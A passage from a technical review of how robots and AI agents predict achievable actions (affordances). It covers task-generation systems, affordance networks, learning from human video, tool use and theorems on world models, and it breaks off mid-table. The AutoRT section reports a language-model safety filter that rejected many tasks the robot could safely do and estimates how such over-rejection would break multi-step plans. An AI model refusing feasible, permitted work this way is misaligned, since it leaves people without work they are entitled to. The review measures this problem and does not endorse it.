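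RoboGen reverses the usual problem by building the scene to suit the task. GPT-4 receives an object's category and moving parts and proposes a task, such as heating a bowl of soup for a microwave with a hinged door and a timer knob. It then chooses the other objects, their sizes and starting positions. If the task is to put a book in a drawer, the prompt requires a drawer larger than the book, which should prevent mismatches such as a pot too tall for its drawer. Wang and colleagues also gave the robot arm a suction cup, because a two-fingered gripper can't hold objects of every size.

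Getting a high share of workable tasks is easier this way than with a scene that somebody else arranged. In one of the 13 scenes that failed, the robot had to load paper into a printer whose 3D model had no moving tray. GPT-4's general knowledge of printers was correct but didn't apply to that printer. Another six of the 155 tasks had faulty rewards or subtasks, such as a reward for unfolding a chair that the robot should have folded. When Wang and colleagues trained robots on 69 of the tasks, about 77% of the training runs succeeded. The failed runs don't show that the tasks were impossible, for the reasons given in the discussion of false negatives.

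AutoRT operated in offices, kitchens and cafeterias as they were. A vision-language model described the robot's camera image and named five objects, and a language model proposed tasks with them. When Ahn and colleagues instead paired each object with a random verb from a list, only 52% of the tasks were feasible, because the pairing produced instructions such as "open keyboard". Asking the language model for tasks on a theme, such as gardening, raised the share of relevant proposals from 28% to 61%. The feasible share fell from 83% to 77%, a difference of only four tasks out of 75.

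### Unusual uses

Language models tend to propose what people ordinarily do with an object, but a scene permits much more. On the arm's table, for example, the pot's lid could serve as a tray for the block. Such uses matter for a prior on achievable tasks, because an agent that considers only the lid's ordinary use may judge a task impossible when it isn't.

In May 2026, Qian, Ha and colleagues tested ten language models on uses of this kind in *CreativityBench*. They built a database of about 4,000 everyday objects that lists each object's parts, the properties of each part and the actions those properties allow. A key, for instance, has a rigid, sharp tip that can cut the tape on a box. They then worked backwards from these entries to create 14,000 tasks that call for a use without naming the object. A model has to choose the object, name the part and explain why it would work.

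The models often picked a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part or property. A robot needs that detail, since a key pressed flat against tape won't cut it. The models did worst on rare uses, and beyond a certain size larger models were hardly better. Skill at logical reasoning did not reliably help either. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 family at discovering new tools.

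Instructions to reason step by step barely improved the feasibility of the solutions. In a pilot study with 100 older puzzles, Qian and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to list the parts of each tool, infer their physical properties and check every constraint. GPT-5.2 graded the solutions from 1 to 5. The average feasibility grade rose from 3.44 to 3.52, and the solutions became less creative. GPT-4.1-mini seems to lack knowledge of the objects more than a procedure for applying that knowledge.

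The database came from a pipeline that relied on a language model, so it may omit some workable uses. A model that names one of these could lose marks for a good answer.

*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, also May 2026) introduced a second benchmark that adds pictures, with generated images of the whole scene, each object and each part in close-up. A model can inspect objects and parts in any order before it answers. Some of the wrong objects have a part that resembles the right one but lacks a property the task needs, such as rigidity. Even the strongest models solved fewer than 25% of the 333 test tasks, and some leading closed models, such as GPT-5.4, could score lower than the open Qwen models. Models focused on prominent but irrelevant objects, overlooked the part that mattered, or assumed a part had properties the picture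 did not show. Both sets of scores date from the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

Qian and colleagues used 868 separate tasks to produce examples of careful searches through the objects and examples of typical mistakes, then trained Qwen3-VL models to prefer the careful searches. This training helped considerably, and in the best case the score more than doubled. The models therefore learned something from targeted examples that they had not learned from general training on text and images. But the test tasks came from the same database as the training tasks, so the gain might be smaller for objects that the database describes badly or not at all.

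### Turning down an impossible task

Every task in these two benchmarks has a solution, because Qian and colleagues built each one from its solution. A model that always names an object is therefore never penalised for failing to refuse, although a robot also needs to recognise when nothing in the room will work.

SayCan gives "done" a fixed success score of 0.1. This is a simple but weak way to stop when the robot can't carry out a request, because driving somewhere is almost always possible. Suppose the request is to vacuum the floor and there is no vacuum cleaner. If "find a sponge" has a language score of 0.05 and a success score of 0.9, its product is 0.045. The robot then sets off for the sponge unless "done" has a language score above 0.45.

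AutoRT can reject tasks it has proposed, and Ahn and colleagues measured how well this worked. The system prompts a language model with a list of rules and a summary of what each of the robot's control methods can do. The rules include physical limits, such as the robot having only one arm and being unable to lift heavy things. For each task, the model either chooses a control method or rejects the task and gives a reason.

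In 64 scenes, people labelled all 259 proposed tasks and found 31 that were unsafe or infeasible. The filter rejected 17 of these, or 55%, and raised the share of acceptable tasks from 88% to 93%. But it also rejected 28 tasks that the robot could have attempted safely, which was more than half of its 45 rejections.

The filter dropped 28 of 228 acceptable tasks, or 12%. This matters little when collecting data, since the robot can do something else, but it would be serious in a planner. If a filter dropped necessary actions at that rate, independently of one another, a five-action plan would keep all its actions only (200/228)⁵ ≈ 52% of the time.

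The filter relied heavily on its written rules. In another test, Ahn and colleagues set up scenes with things the robot should leave alone, such as sharp objects and lifelike toy animals, and prompted the system to propose unsuitable tasks. With a minimal prompt, the filter rejected 4 of 36 unsuitable tasks. With the full rules, it rejected 34 of 36 and kept all 13 acceptable ones. The rules mostly concerned safety in these scenes, so the result is weaker evidence about physical limits. But as in the block-stacking experiment, people supplied the constraints and the language model applied them.

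Robots can often fail at tasks that their surroundings permit. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks. When a person steered the robot, 82% of the attempts succeeded. A scripted routine for picking things up succeeded 21% of the time, and RT-2, a vision-language-action model, 4.7% of the time. The three methods received different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, the person and RT-2 controlled the same kind of robot, and the person's success rate suggests that most of the tasks the person received were achievable. A language model that judges tasks from a description of the room can come close to the person's success rate, but it cannot work out RT-2's rate unless somebody measures it and puts it in the prompt.

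## How well do learned affordances carry over to new objects, tools and bodies?

A prior on achievable tasks matters most when the agent has no attempts of its own to learn from, because the object or tool is new to it or the training data came from a different body. In visuomotor affordance learning, the robot opened unfamiliar drawers, but only after a person had controlled the same arm through hundreds of similar episodes.

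### Objects the gripper has never touched

In *Where2Act*, Mo, Guibas and colleagues (2021) trained networks to judge where and how a robot gripper can act on an object, using a separate network for each of six short actions, such as pushing, pulling, and grasping and dragging upwards. Each network receives a depth scan or photograph of the object. For every visible point on a moving part, it proposes 100 gripper orientations and predicts how likely the action is to succeed with each. The average of these predictions is the point's *actionability* score. For example, if the network predicts 0.9 for 40 of the orientations at a point on a drawer handle and 0.1 for the other 60, that point's actionability is 0.42.

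The labels came from trial and error in a physics simulator. A two-finger gripper tried actions on cabinets, kettles and doors, and the program recorded whether the part moved as intended. Only 1% of random pulls succeeded, because handles take up little of an object's surface. The training set contained about 10,000 successful trials per action, which required about a million attempts for pulling. In a later phase, half of the new attempts went to places the network already rated highly.

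Mo and colleagues trained on ten categories of object and held out five others (buckets, pots, safes, tables and washing machines). The table gives the share of proposed actions that worked in the simulator:

| Action | Test objects | Random proposals | Where2Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| push | new objects, training categories | 6.8% | 28.5% |
| push | new categories | 3.8% | 14.7% |
| pull | new objects, training categories | 1.1% | 7.5% |
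| pull | new categories | 1.6% | 7.9% |

On objects from new categories, the network's pushes succeed half as often, but so do random pushes, so the network keeps roughly a fourfold advantage. To pull such an object successfully, an agent acting at random would need about 65 attempts on average, and one using the network's scores would need about 13. Even with the scores, more than nine in ten pulls fail.

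Mo and colleagues also tried random actions and compared the results with the network's predictions, using the F-score, which is 100% only if the network predicts every success and raises no false alarms. For pushing, the network scored 44% in the training categories and 27% in new ones, against 12% and 7% for random guesses.

The predicted likelihoods are not accurate probabilities, however. In the success test, the program chose only among options rated above 0.5, yet just 7.5% of the pulls worked. This is probably because the network was trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, whereas about 99 in 100 random pulls fail. Correcting for the true rate turns a prediction of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, into odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. An agent can use such scores to rank the points on a drawer. To use them as a prior, it would also need to know how often pulls succeed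 on that kind of object, which it doesn't know for a new category.

ActAIM, the system in *Self-Supervised Learning of Action Affordances as Interaction Modes* (Wang, Dvornik and colleagues, 2023), does not use the six fixed actions or the simulator's report of which part moved. Its gripper tries to grasp at a point and then moves a fixed distance in any direction. The attempt counts as a success if the depth images before and after differ enough. Because random attempts mostly produce easy effects, such as pushing a door, ActAIM clusters the successful attempts by how the image changed and draws further attempts from the clusters so that rarer effects turn up more often. A network then learns a code for each kind of change, or *interaction mode*. Given a code and a scan, it picks a point, an orientation and a direction.

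ActAIM scores each point by the highest predicted success among 100 random combinations of orientation and direction, whereas Where2Act takes an average. With the maximum, the handle in the example would score 0.9 instead of 0.42. The maximum suits a prior on achievable tasks better, because one workable grasp is enough to open the drawer, while the average also depends on how good the other proposals are.

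Wang and colleagues tested ActAIM in simulation on pots, kettles and switches, which were absent from training, as well as on familiar categories. An action succeeded if some moving part shifted by at least 10%:

| Test objects | Random | Where2Act | ActAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| training objects in new positions | 9.8% | 13.5% | 38.9% |
| new objects, training categories | 9.5% | 15.5% | 29.1% |
| new categories | 9.9% | 10.7% | 23.3% |

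The published average for Where2Act in new categories is 5.3%, but its three entries average 10.7%. Random actions worked about equally often in all three rows, so ActAIM does perform worse as the objects become less familiar. The comparison with Where2Act is less secure because Wang and colleagues gave it a scan of the whole object, while its designers had supplied only the movable parts.

In new categories, ActAIM succeeds more often but doesn't find a wider variety of interaction modes. One published measure multiplies the success rate by the share of an object's possible modes that the system found. Dividing this measure by the success rate shows that random actions found 97% to 100% of the modes in the three new categories, while ActAIM found 72% to 90%. When the systems had to reach a particular result shown in an image, ActAIM did far better than Where2Act in the training categories.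 In new categories the two were nearly level, at 23.4% and 23.3% for closing movements and 14.1% and 13.5% for opening ones.

In both simulations the gripper floats with no arm behind it, so a point can score highly even if no real arm could reach it. Mo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the classical idea of an affordance takes the agent's body into account. *Sim2Real²* (2023) describes using Where2Act on a real arm by having a motion planner try the highest-rated actions one by one until it finds one the arm can carry out. *Learning Agent-Aware Affordances for Closed-Loop Interaction with Articulated Objects* (Schiavi, Wulkop and colleagues, 2022) instead makes the prediction depend on the whole robot. This worked better than a prediction based only on the shape of the gripper, and their mobile robot opened a real oven in 71% of attempts and closed it in 72%.

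### Learning from human hands

People touch far more objects than robots do, and video of them is plentiful. Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues (2023), in *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics*, built a system called VRB that learns from such video where to touch an object and which way to move afterwards. It extracts the training examples in three steps:

1. A detector finds the first frame in which a hand touches an object.
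2. The program marks the points where the edge of the hand meets the object and traces the hand's path from then on, correcting for movement of the camera.
3. It transfers the points and the path to an earlier frame with no hand in view, because a robot's camera will show no human hand.

A network then learns to predict the contact points and the path from that earlier frame. Bahl and colleagues accept that an affordance is meaningful only if there is an actor to carry it out, but they describe their format as "agnostic to the morphological differences across robots". They argue that a planner can usually bring a known arm to a given point, so the hard part is choosing the point and the direction.

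In a test of this, two kinds of robot collected 30 to 150 episodes per task using actions that VRB proposed. The robots then either replayed the episodes closest to a goal image or learned to imitate them. Across eight tasks, with ten runs per method, VRB's average success rate was 57%. The best alternative, which predicts contact regions from human video but no direction, averaged 25%, and random actions averaged 14%. VRB's success rates ranged from 90–100% for opening a door or drawer to 10–30% for a task with a knife. These figures measure how useful the collected data were, so they test the predicted affordances only indirectly.

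A contact point also doesn't specify the gripper's angle, and VRB's robots sampled one. *RoboPCA* (2026) explains that if a separate program chooses the grasp, it may not fit the predicted point, and the attempt can fail. RoboPCA predicts the point and the gripper's pose together, working out the pose from the line between the demonstrator's fingers and the direction of the palm.

Bharadhwaj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used human video more directly in *Zero-Shot Robot Manipulation from Passive Human Videos* than in their work on imagined goals. Their network takes an image of a scene and predicts how the palm of a person's hand would move and turn over the next two seconds. It leaves out the fingers because a two-finger gripper has nothing to match them. The robot arm then moves its gripper along the predicted path, without any robot data or practice.

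When any sensible change counted as success, such as opening a closed drawer, the arm succeeded in 50% of 100 trials with five objects. When trained on only 30% of the videos, it succeeded in 14%. When it had to reproduce the result shown in a goal image, it succeeded in 37% of 120 trials. A baseline that calculated how points in the scene had to move and pushed in the main direction succeeded in 12%.

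In about 40% of the failures without a goal image, the gripper never touched the object. In the other 60%, it made contact but the predicted motion was not feasible. For example, it pressed on the side of a bowl until the bowl toppled. In one task the gripper held a spatula, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues had to limit the gripper's vertical movement to 1 cm so that the spatula wouldn't hit the table and fall out. They set this limit manually because the videos of human hands contained no information about this robot's grip.

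### How much depends on the body

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, measured how much is lost when affordances are transferred from a human hand to a robot gripper. People touch objects over broad patches, often on one side, but a two-finger gripper needs a pair of opposite spots it can reach and squeeze. Their network starts from a 3D scan and the patch a person would touch, removes the points a gripper can't use, and rebuilds the rest into a pattern that suits the gripper. They trained it on more than 27,000 object-action pairs, each with a human label and a label checked with a simulated robot.

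On a real arm with 12 objects and four kinds of action, using the human patches unchanged gave 58.3% success. The converted patches gave 86.5% over 480 trials, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. Human patches therefore carried over only partly to the robot's body. The network receives no description of the gripper, so a very different gripper would need new training labels.

*Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* describes a more direct test, in which the arm stays the same and the gripper changes. One gripper opens to 85 mm and the other to 140 mm, so Gibson's five-inch cube would fit only the second. In simulation, the robot tried five approaches to each point that people had marked as graspable, and the point kept its label if at least one approach ended in a stable lift. A network then learned to predict the usable points from a scan of the object and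 21 numbers describing the robot's reach, gripper and joints.

This network outperformed an otherwise identical one that didn't receive the 21 numbers. Unlike most of the results in this section, this comparison tests predictions of what a given body can do. However, the labels can only shrink the regions that people marked, so they leave out any spot that suits a gripper but that no person would use.

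Some of what people know about an object, such as where to touch it, does carry over to robots. *AffordanceWAM* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a *world action model*, which predicts the next camera frames together with the robot's next movements. The model also predicts an affordance map, a pixel mask that marks the object the task needs and the region to touch, and a version of the map drawn over the camera image. More than 300 hours of human video trained only the part that predicts frames and maps. About 400,000 robot recordings trained both that part and the part that controls the arm.

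To separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the human video, You and colleagues trained the system with and without each. The table gives success rates in simulated kitchens, averaged over three training runs with 1,200 test episodes each:

| Training video | Without affordance maps | With affordance maps |
|---|---|---|
| robot only | 57.3% | 63.7% |
| robot and human | 55.1% | 69.4% |

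Adding human video lowered success by 2.2 points when the system predicted only ordinary frames, but raised it by 5.7 points when the system also predicted the maps. Most of that gain came from the last 40% of the video, which added 4.2 points, while the first 60% added 1.5. The pattern is reliable, since results for the same setting varied by only about half a point between runs.

You and colleagues conclude that affordance is what makes human video useful to a robot. The results in the four settings support a slightly weaker claim, because they don't show whether a simpler shared label, such as an outline of the relevant object, would have worked as well. All the figures are policy success rates, and nobody tested how well the affordance maps predicted what the robot could do.

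On a real robot, AffordanceWAM succeeded in 56 of 75 trials of simple pick-and-place tasks, compared with 32 for Cosmos Policy, which was trained on the same 50 recordings per task. The two models differ in more than the affordance maps, so the comparison is weak evidence about affordances in particular. In the simulated kitchens, Cosmos Policy reached 67.1% with 50 demonstrations per task, close to the 69.4% that AffordanceWAM reached with 300.

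The results support Gibson's claim that affordances depend on the body, though some parts of an affordance depend on it more than others. The right region to touch often stays the same when a gripper replaces a hand, but the exact contact points, the angle of approach and the motion often change. Infants who had learned to judge slopes as crawlers had to learn again as walkers, and they repeated their old mistakes. More carries over when robots borrow contact regions from people, probably because the test objects were mostly household goods. People design handles, lids and knobs to be held in a particular place, and a two-finger gripper can roughly copy a human pinch. There is much less evidence for objects without such parts, and for robots whose hands work on a different principle, such as suction.

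### Tools the robot has never held

A tool changes what an arm can do, much as a new gripper does. In *A²-VLA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent guesses what a tool affords and can test the guess in simulation before the real robot moves. The three tasks were moving a keyring from one peg to another, cutting through sand and putting the cut portion in a bowl, and lifting a plate from a rack to the top level. A person first steered the robot through each task with 5 to 12 tools, ten times per tool. The agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, rebuilds those scenes in a simulator and works out which part of each tool does the job.

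It describes that part with 12 numbers. For a hook, three give its position, six give the line along which it runs, and three give the direction in which the hook opens. To try the description on another tool, a program looks for an arm movement that takes the new tool's working part along the path that the old tool's working part followed. It minimises

Σₜ mismatch(new part at step t, old part at step t) + roughness of the movement

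subject to what the arm can reach without a collision. The wrist may therefore move quite differently with the two tools, as long as their working parts move alike.

In the keyring task, the hook in the demonstration carries the ring on a nearly horizontal stretch at its base. On one unfamiliar tool, the agent's initial choice of region missed the ring altogether. It then tested other places and angles:

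1. The chosen region failed to enter the ring.
2. The region entered the ring but tilted forward, and the ring slid off during the lift.
3. The ring stayed on.

The agent's revised rule for finding the hook is to choose a flat or slightly hollow stretch near the tip of the tool and keep that stretch nearly horizontal throughout the lift. The agent keeps a library of rules that work, with notes on when they apply.

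In simulated trials with unfamiliar tools (60 to 80 per task), movements based on the agent's final choices succeeded 86.1% of the time on average, compared with 37.8% when GPT-6 Astra named the working part without any testing. The agent's rules alone, before any revision in simulation, reached about 62%, so the rules and the revisions each contributed roughly half of the gain. This comparison favors the agent because its feedback came from the same kind of simulated trial used to score it.

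The rules also transferred more reliably when they were based on several different tools. In the keyring task, rules based on one demonstration tool succeeded in 56% of trials on average, but the rate for individual new tools ranged from 0% to 100%, evidently because the agent could not tell from one tool which features mattered. With five demonstration tools, the average was 81% and every new tool fell between 79% and 86%.

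For the real robot, Zhou and colleagues fed the 12 numbers to π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and trained it on the demonstrations. The table gives average success over the three tasks, with 50 trials per task in each column, or 20 where the agent steered the arm itself:

| Method | Tools from the demonstrations | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without affordances | 22.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra controls the arm directly | 26.7% | 25.0% |
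| A²-VLA without simulation tests | 35.3% | 22.0% |
| A²-VLA | 46.0% | 35.3% |
| A²-VLA's policy with affordances from a person | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Without affordances, π0.5 lost almost all its skill when only the tool changed, which suggests that it had learned movements for particular tools. A²-VLA, which uses affordances, kept about three quarters of its success rate. Much of this result comes from simulation tests, where the robot succeeded with new tools in 53 of 150 trials when it used affordances and 33 when it did not, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Direct control by GPT-6 Astra was slightly better than A²-VLA at cutting sand with new tools (6 of 20 trials against 13 of 50), but there were too few trials to tell which is better.

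In the simulated trials, the agent chooses which part of a tool to use and then sees whether that part does the job, which comes close to testing a prediction of what the tool can do. But the system is meant for new tools that can perform the same task, so the agent never had to judge a tool useless. An agent choosing between a ladle and a sponge for the keyring needs to make that judgement too.

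The trials on the real robot measure the affordances and the robot's skill together. Even when a person specified the working part of a new tool, the robot failed more than half the time. The tasks were achievable and the tool was described as well as a person could describe it, so most of these failures probably came from the robot's lack of skill. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the policy sometimes doesn't follow correct guidance.

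## Does a capable agent need a separate affordance model?

AffordanceWAM and A²-VLA both add an affordance predictor to a policy that could already act. Many robot policies have no such predictor. When they avoid hopeless actions, it is because nobody demonstrated those actions or because the actions never earned a reward.

### Why add one, and why not

A separate affordance model seems redundant if an agent has an accurate value function, which already gives a low value to pulling on a locked drawer. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) trace the wider view that agents don't need a model to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. They add that agents trained without a model now handle a wide range of tasks, which largely supports his view.

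An extra model also makes mistakes, like the wrong affordance lists that made the block-stacking planner fail. An, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection for vision-language-action models in *Wiring Matters*. A module that predicts where a robot should touch the scene does so from the image and the instruction, which the policy already receives, so it adds no information and can only put what is there in a more explicit format.

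One argument for a separate affordance model is that a value function mixes what is possible with what is wanted. Suppose the arm has learned values for putting the block in the drawer, and its new job is to set the block on the pot's lid. Its old values are still highest for opening the drawer, so it has to relearn them, even though the drawer still slides and the block can still be lifted. This argument is weaker for a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input, but only when the new goal is like the ones it trained on. An agent can also learn what is possible before its values are accurate, which is why masks help early in training. Finally, people can read and correct an explicit list of affordances. If someone locks the drawer, a designer can delete one pair from the list, whereas a policy network has no single place to make that change.

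The evidence for reuse is weaker than the argument for it. Khetarpal and colleagues kept the same written rules when they moved from three blocks to five and seven, and the rules helped each time. But the instruction was always to bring the blocks close together, so the experiment tested reuse across scenes but not across rewards.

### What a capable policy must already contain

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that is good enough at long tasks must have learned how its environment works, whether or not anyone gave it a model. Their agent is a goal-conditioned policy whose goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach the handle, then open the drawer", or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent is competent to depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1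 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, and never chooses at random.

In the proof, the agent must choose between two bets. Suppose pulling the handle opens the drawer with an unknown probability p. The arm can achieve its goal in two ways. It can move left first, then pull the handle ten times, shutting the drawer between pulls, and open it at most k times. Or it can move right first, then pull ten times in the same way and open it more than k times. The first move commits the arm to one bet, so a competent arm moves towards the likelier one.

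Let p be 0.7. For k = 6, the chance of at most six openings in ten attempts is 0.35, so the arm moves right. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it moves left. An observer who knows nothing about drawers can estimate p as 0.7 from this switch at seven out of ten. Now let δ be 0.5, so that the arm may accept a bet half as good as the best one. It could then move either way for k = 6 and k = 7, but not for k = 5 or k = 8, so the observer's estimate would range from 0.6 to 0.8.

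With longer tasks the estimate p̂ gets closer to the truth:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.20 at depth 11, 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. With δ = 0.5, the maximum error at depth 101 rises to 0.09. So even an agent that often fails must have learned accurate probabilities if it is competent at very long tasks.

Short tasks require much less of an agent. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only the next step even if no transition probabilities can be recovered from its policy. To open a drawer in one move, a robot arm needs to know only that pulling works better than pushing, and it would pull whether that worked 90% of the time or 2%. An agent can therefore pick the best action without knowing whether the scene affords the result.

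They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, training the agent on records of random behaviour. At every depth tested, the agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true values on average, and the average error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest.

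The afforded set depends only on the intents and the transition probabilities p, so anyone who can recover p from the policy can work out whether (drawer, open) belongs to the set.

However, the guarantee has two gaps that matter for predicting which tasks an agent can achieve. First, it is weak for rare outcomes. If an action works 1% of the time, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.014 even for a perfect agent, so the bound is larger than the probability itself. Second, it assumes that every state can be reached from every other. In such an environment, an agent with unlimited time can reach any state with certainty, so every goal of the form "eventually reach this state" is achievable from the start. The assumption fails for a robot that can break a plate or one facing a drawer that nothing will ever unlock.

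Richens and colleagues read their result as a reason to build explicit models, since an agent can't avoid learning one. The result equally supports training the policy without a separate module, because a capable policy already contains the probabilities. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not whether the agent uses it, for example to plan. Experiments would have to show whether an explicit module makes an agent better or quicker to train.

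In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and for agents that can't see the whole state. The second extension is a doubtful fit for cases such as a locked drawer that looks like an unlocked one, for reasons Cifuentes points out. The goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. There is also no time limit, so the best behaviour after the first move is to wander at random until the right state comes up. The theorem might fail if slowness were penalised.

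### Accurate only for the afforded actions

No real agent is competent at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that guarantees covering all goals are generally unattainable, and that competence on a small set of goals certifies only some of the transitions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a model only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

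Khetarpal and colleagues adapted the theorem to affordances. Their agent has a fixed afforded set of options, and they judge it against the best agent with the same set. It may fall short of that agent's success rate by more than ζ on some tasks, but the probability of this on a randomly drawn task is below δ. The conclusion covers only afforded pairs:

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ φ + ε ) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ)

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)). The term φ is the error that can remain even if the agent never exceeds its allowance ζ. The term ε is an extra margin for the tasks on which it does. In the proof, n counts how often the task repeats the option, and a task with n repetitions has depth 2n + 1.

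With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these limits:

| Repetitions | Depth of the task | Error, with at least 97% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 51 | below 0.31 |
| 100 | 201 | below 0.11 |
| 400 | 801 | below 0.04 |

Those tasks are very long. CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that researchers use to test robots on long jobs, strings together five instructions.

The bound also assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which is implausible for the tasks in the proof. For example, an arm might estimate that a handle holds 90% of the time when the true figure is 70%. With 100 repetitions, it would misjudge nearly every task in which k lies between 70 and 89, all because of that one error, and the method would return 0.9.

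Even where the theorem applies, it does not cover actions outside the afforded set, so an agent's competence within the set is not evidence that the set is complete.

### An affordance expert inside the policy

Three 2026 studies tested whether an explicit affordance module helps a vision-language-action model. In all three, "affordance" means a region to act on, so the module does not judge whether the task is possible.

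*AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) is the most elaborate version. It starts from π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, and divides the work among three sub-networks, called experts. The first interprets the image and the instruction. The second, the affordance expert, predicts a compact picture of the target object, a map of where to touch it, and its 3D shape and position. The third uses the output of the other two to produce the movements. Information flows only forwards, so the affordance expert has no access to the action it is supposed to guide.

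The affordance expert first trains alone on 8.8 million examples of locating and pointing at things. All three experts then train together on simulated robot data with affordance labels, and finally on the target tasks.

The table gives success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and the average number of instructions completed in a row on CALVIN, out of five:

| Version | LIBERO | CALVIN |
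|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.4% | 3.84 |
| π0 design, same simulated robot data, no affordances | 92.4% | 3.93 |
| AffordanceVLA | 95.8% | 4.33 |
| AffordanceVLA without the second stage | 86.2% | 3.81 |
| affordance expert frozen after the first stage | 67.1% | 2.83 |
| the three predictions can't draw on one another | 90.3% | 3.89 |

The full system beats both versions without affordances, by a small margin on LIBERO and a clearer one on CALVIN. The version in the second row is the fairer comparison because it uses the same simulated robot data, although it lacks the 8.8 million examples. Removing any one of the three predictions lowered the LIBERO score by 1.2 to 2.6 points.

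The systems in the last three rows each have an affordance expert, and on LIBERO each does worse than plain π0. Freezing the expert hurt performance by far the most. Yu and colleagues conclude that the affordance predictions have to adapt to the control policy during training. That counts against one argument for a separate model, which is that designers can train it once and reuse it anywhere.

The gains were larger when conditions differed from those in training. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as the camera position, the lighting and the wording of instructions, AffordanceVLA succeeded 62.9% of the time, compared with 45.5% for π0. But π0.5, which has no affordance expert, reached 84.2%, so a better base model helped more than the added expert. π0.5 was far ahead of AffordanceVLA when the camera or the robot changed, and about level with it when the wording or the layout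 did. Yu and colleagues observe that π0.5 also has some help of this kind, since its developers trained it with intermediate targets, such as bounding boxes, that it doesn't have to produce when it runs.

Real-robot tests also compared AffordanceVLA with π0, using 15 trials per task. In two of the tasks, the robot saw the same drawer and was told either to pick something up or to close the drawer. AffordanceVLA succeeded in 87% of the pick-up trials and 100% of the closing trials, compared with 47% and 40% for π0. With a toaster, π0 often tried to grasp when it should have pressed the button. The affordance expert seems to help the policy follow the instruction instead of defaulting to its most common movement. However, the real-robot comparison didn't include a version trained on the same data without affordances, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

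AffordanceVLA computes affordance predictions every time it acts, and Yu and colleagues report no test that removes them from a trained policy. They did find that randomly disturbing the predictions during training raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 61.3% to 62.9%, so the action expert does slightly better if it learns not to rely on them completely.

### Affordances in training only

*AffordVLA* (Kong, Su and colleagues, 2026), a different system from Afford-VLA, uses a separate affordance module during training and removes it from the finished robot. For each camera image, this fixed "teacher" uses a vision-language model to name the part that matters for the instruction, such as "hammer handle". A segmentation network then turns that phrase and the image into a grid of features that pick out the part. An added training term pushes the policy's own visual features, at the twelfth of its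 18 layers, to resemble the teacher's.

The policy took 80.4 milliseconds to choose its movements, and π0.5, whose vision and language network it shares, took 80.2. Kong and colleagues also built a version of π0.5 that receives the teacher's mask as an extra image. That version took 206.9 milliseconds, reducing the rate of decisions from 12.5 to 4.8 per second.

The slower version also did worse than plain π0.5 on most of eight real tasks, such as pouring water and sweeping a table, while AffordVLA had the best overall results. Poor masks probably do not fully explain the slower version's performance, because the teacher did well on a separate test with unfamiliar kinds of object. Kong and colleagues suggest that an extra mask disrupts the visual features the network learned in pretraining. The mask did help in a few tasks, including one where the robot had to find a pen holder in clutter.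 With 15 trials per model, small differences between tasks mean little.

In simulation, AffordVLA learned each of five two-armed tasks from 50 demonstrations in tidy scenes. It then succeeded in 61.2% of trials in similar scenes and 28.8% in cluttered ones with altered lighting and textures, compared with 31.6% and 6.6% for π0. That comparison overstates the effect of affordances, since AffordVLA starts from the newer π0.5. A better test compares the same model with and without the added training term. The term raised success on several of the five tasks, and the model reached an average success rate of 45% about 5,200 steps sooner in a 30,000-step training run. This faster learning from the same demonstrations is what one would expect if affordances mainly help during learning.

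### How the connection changes the result

An and colleagues asked why similar additions help some systems and harm others. They kept the policy, data and amount of training fixed, and varied only how they attached a small affordance *head*, an extra output network that takes the policy's internal features as input. The head predicts a heatmap of where the gripper will next touch something. Its training labels come from replaying demonstrations in the simulator, which records every contact. Each label is a blob of fixed size, so the heatmap always marks some location and cannot show that nothing in the scene will work.

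They varied the connection in three ways:

1. **Whether the head's errors can change the backbone**, the large pretrained network that reads images and text. A *stop-gradient* lets the head read the backbone's features without altering them.
2. **How the head's features reach the action network.** The program either adds them to the visual features, or joins the two sets and mixes them through a learned layer.
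3. **The starting strength of that link.** It begins either at zero, so that at first the policy ignores the head, or at random values, so that the head affects the policy from the first step.

The table gives success rates on LIBERO. The "Goal" tasks depend most on understanding the instruction, and the "Long" tasks have several stages. The average also includes two easier groups:

| Version | Goal | Long | Average of all four groups |
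|---|---|---|---|
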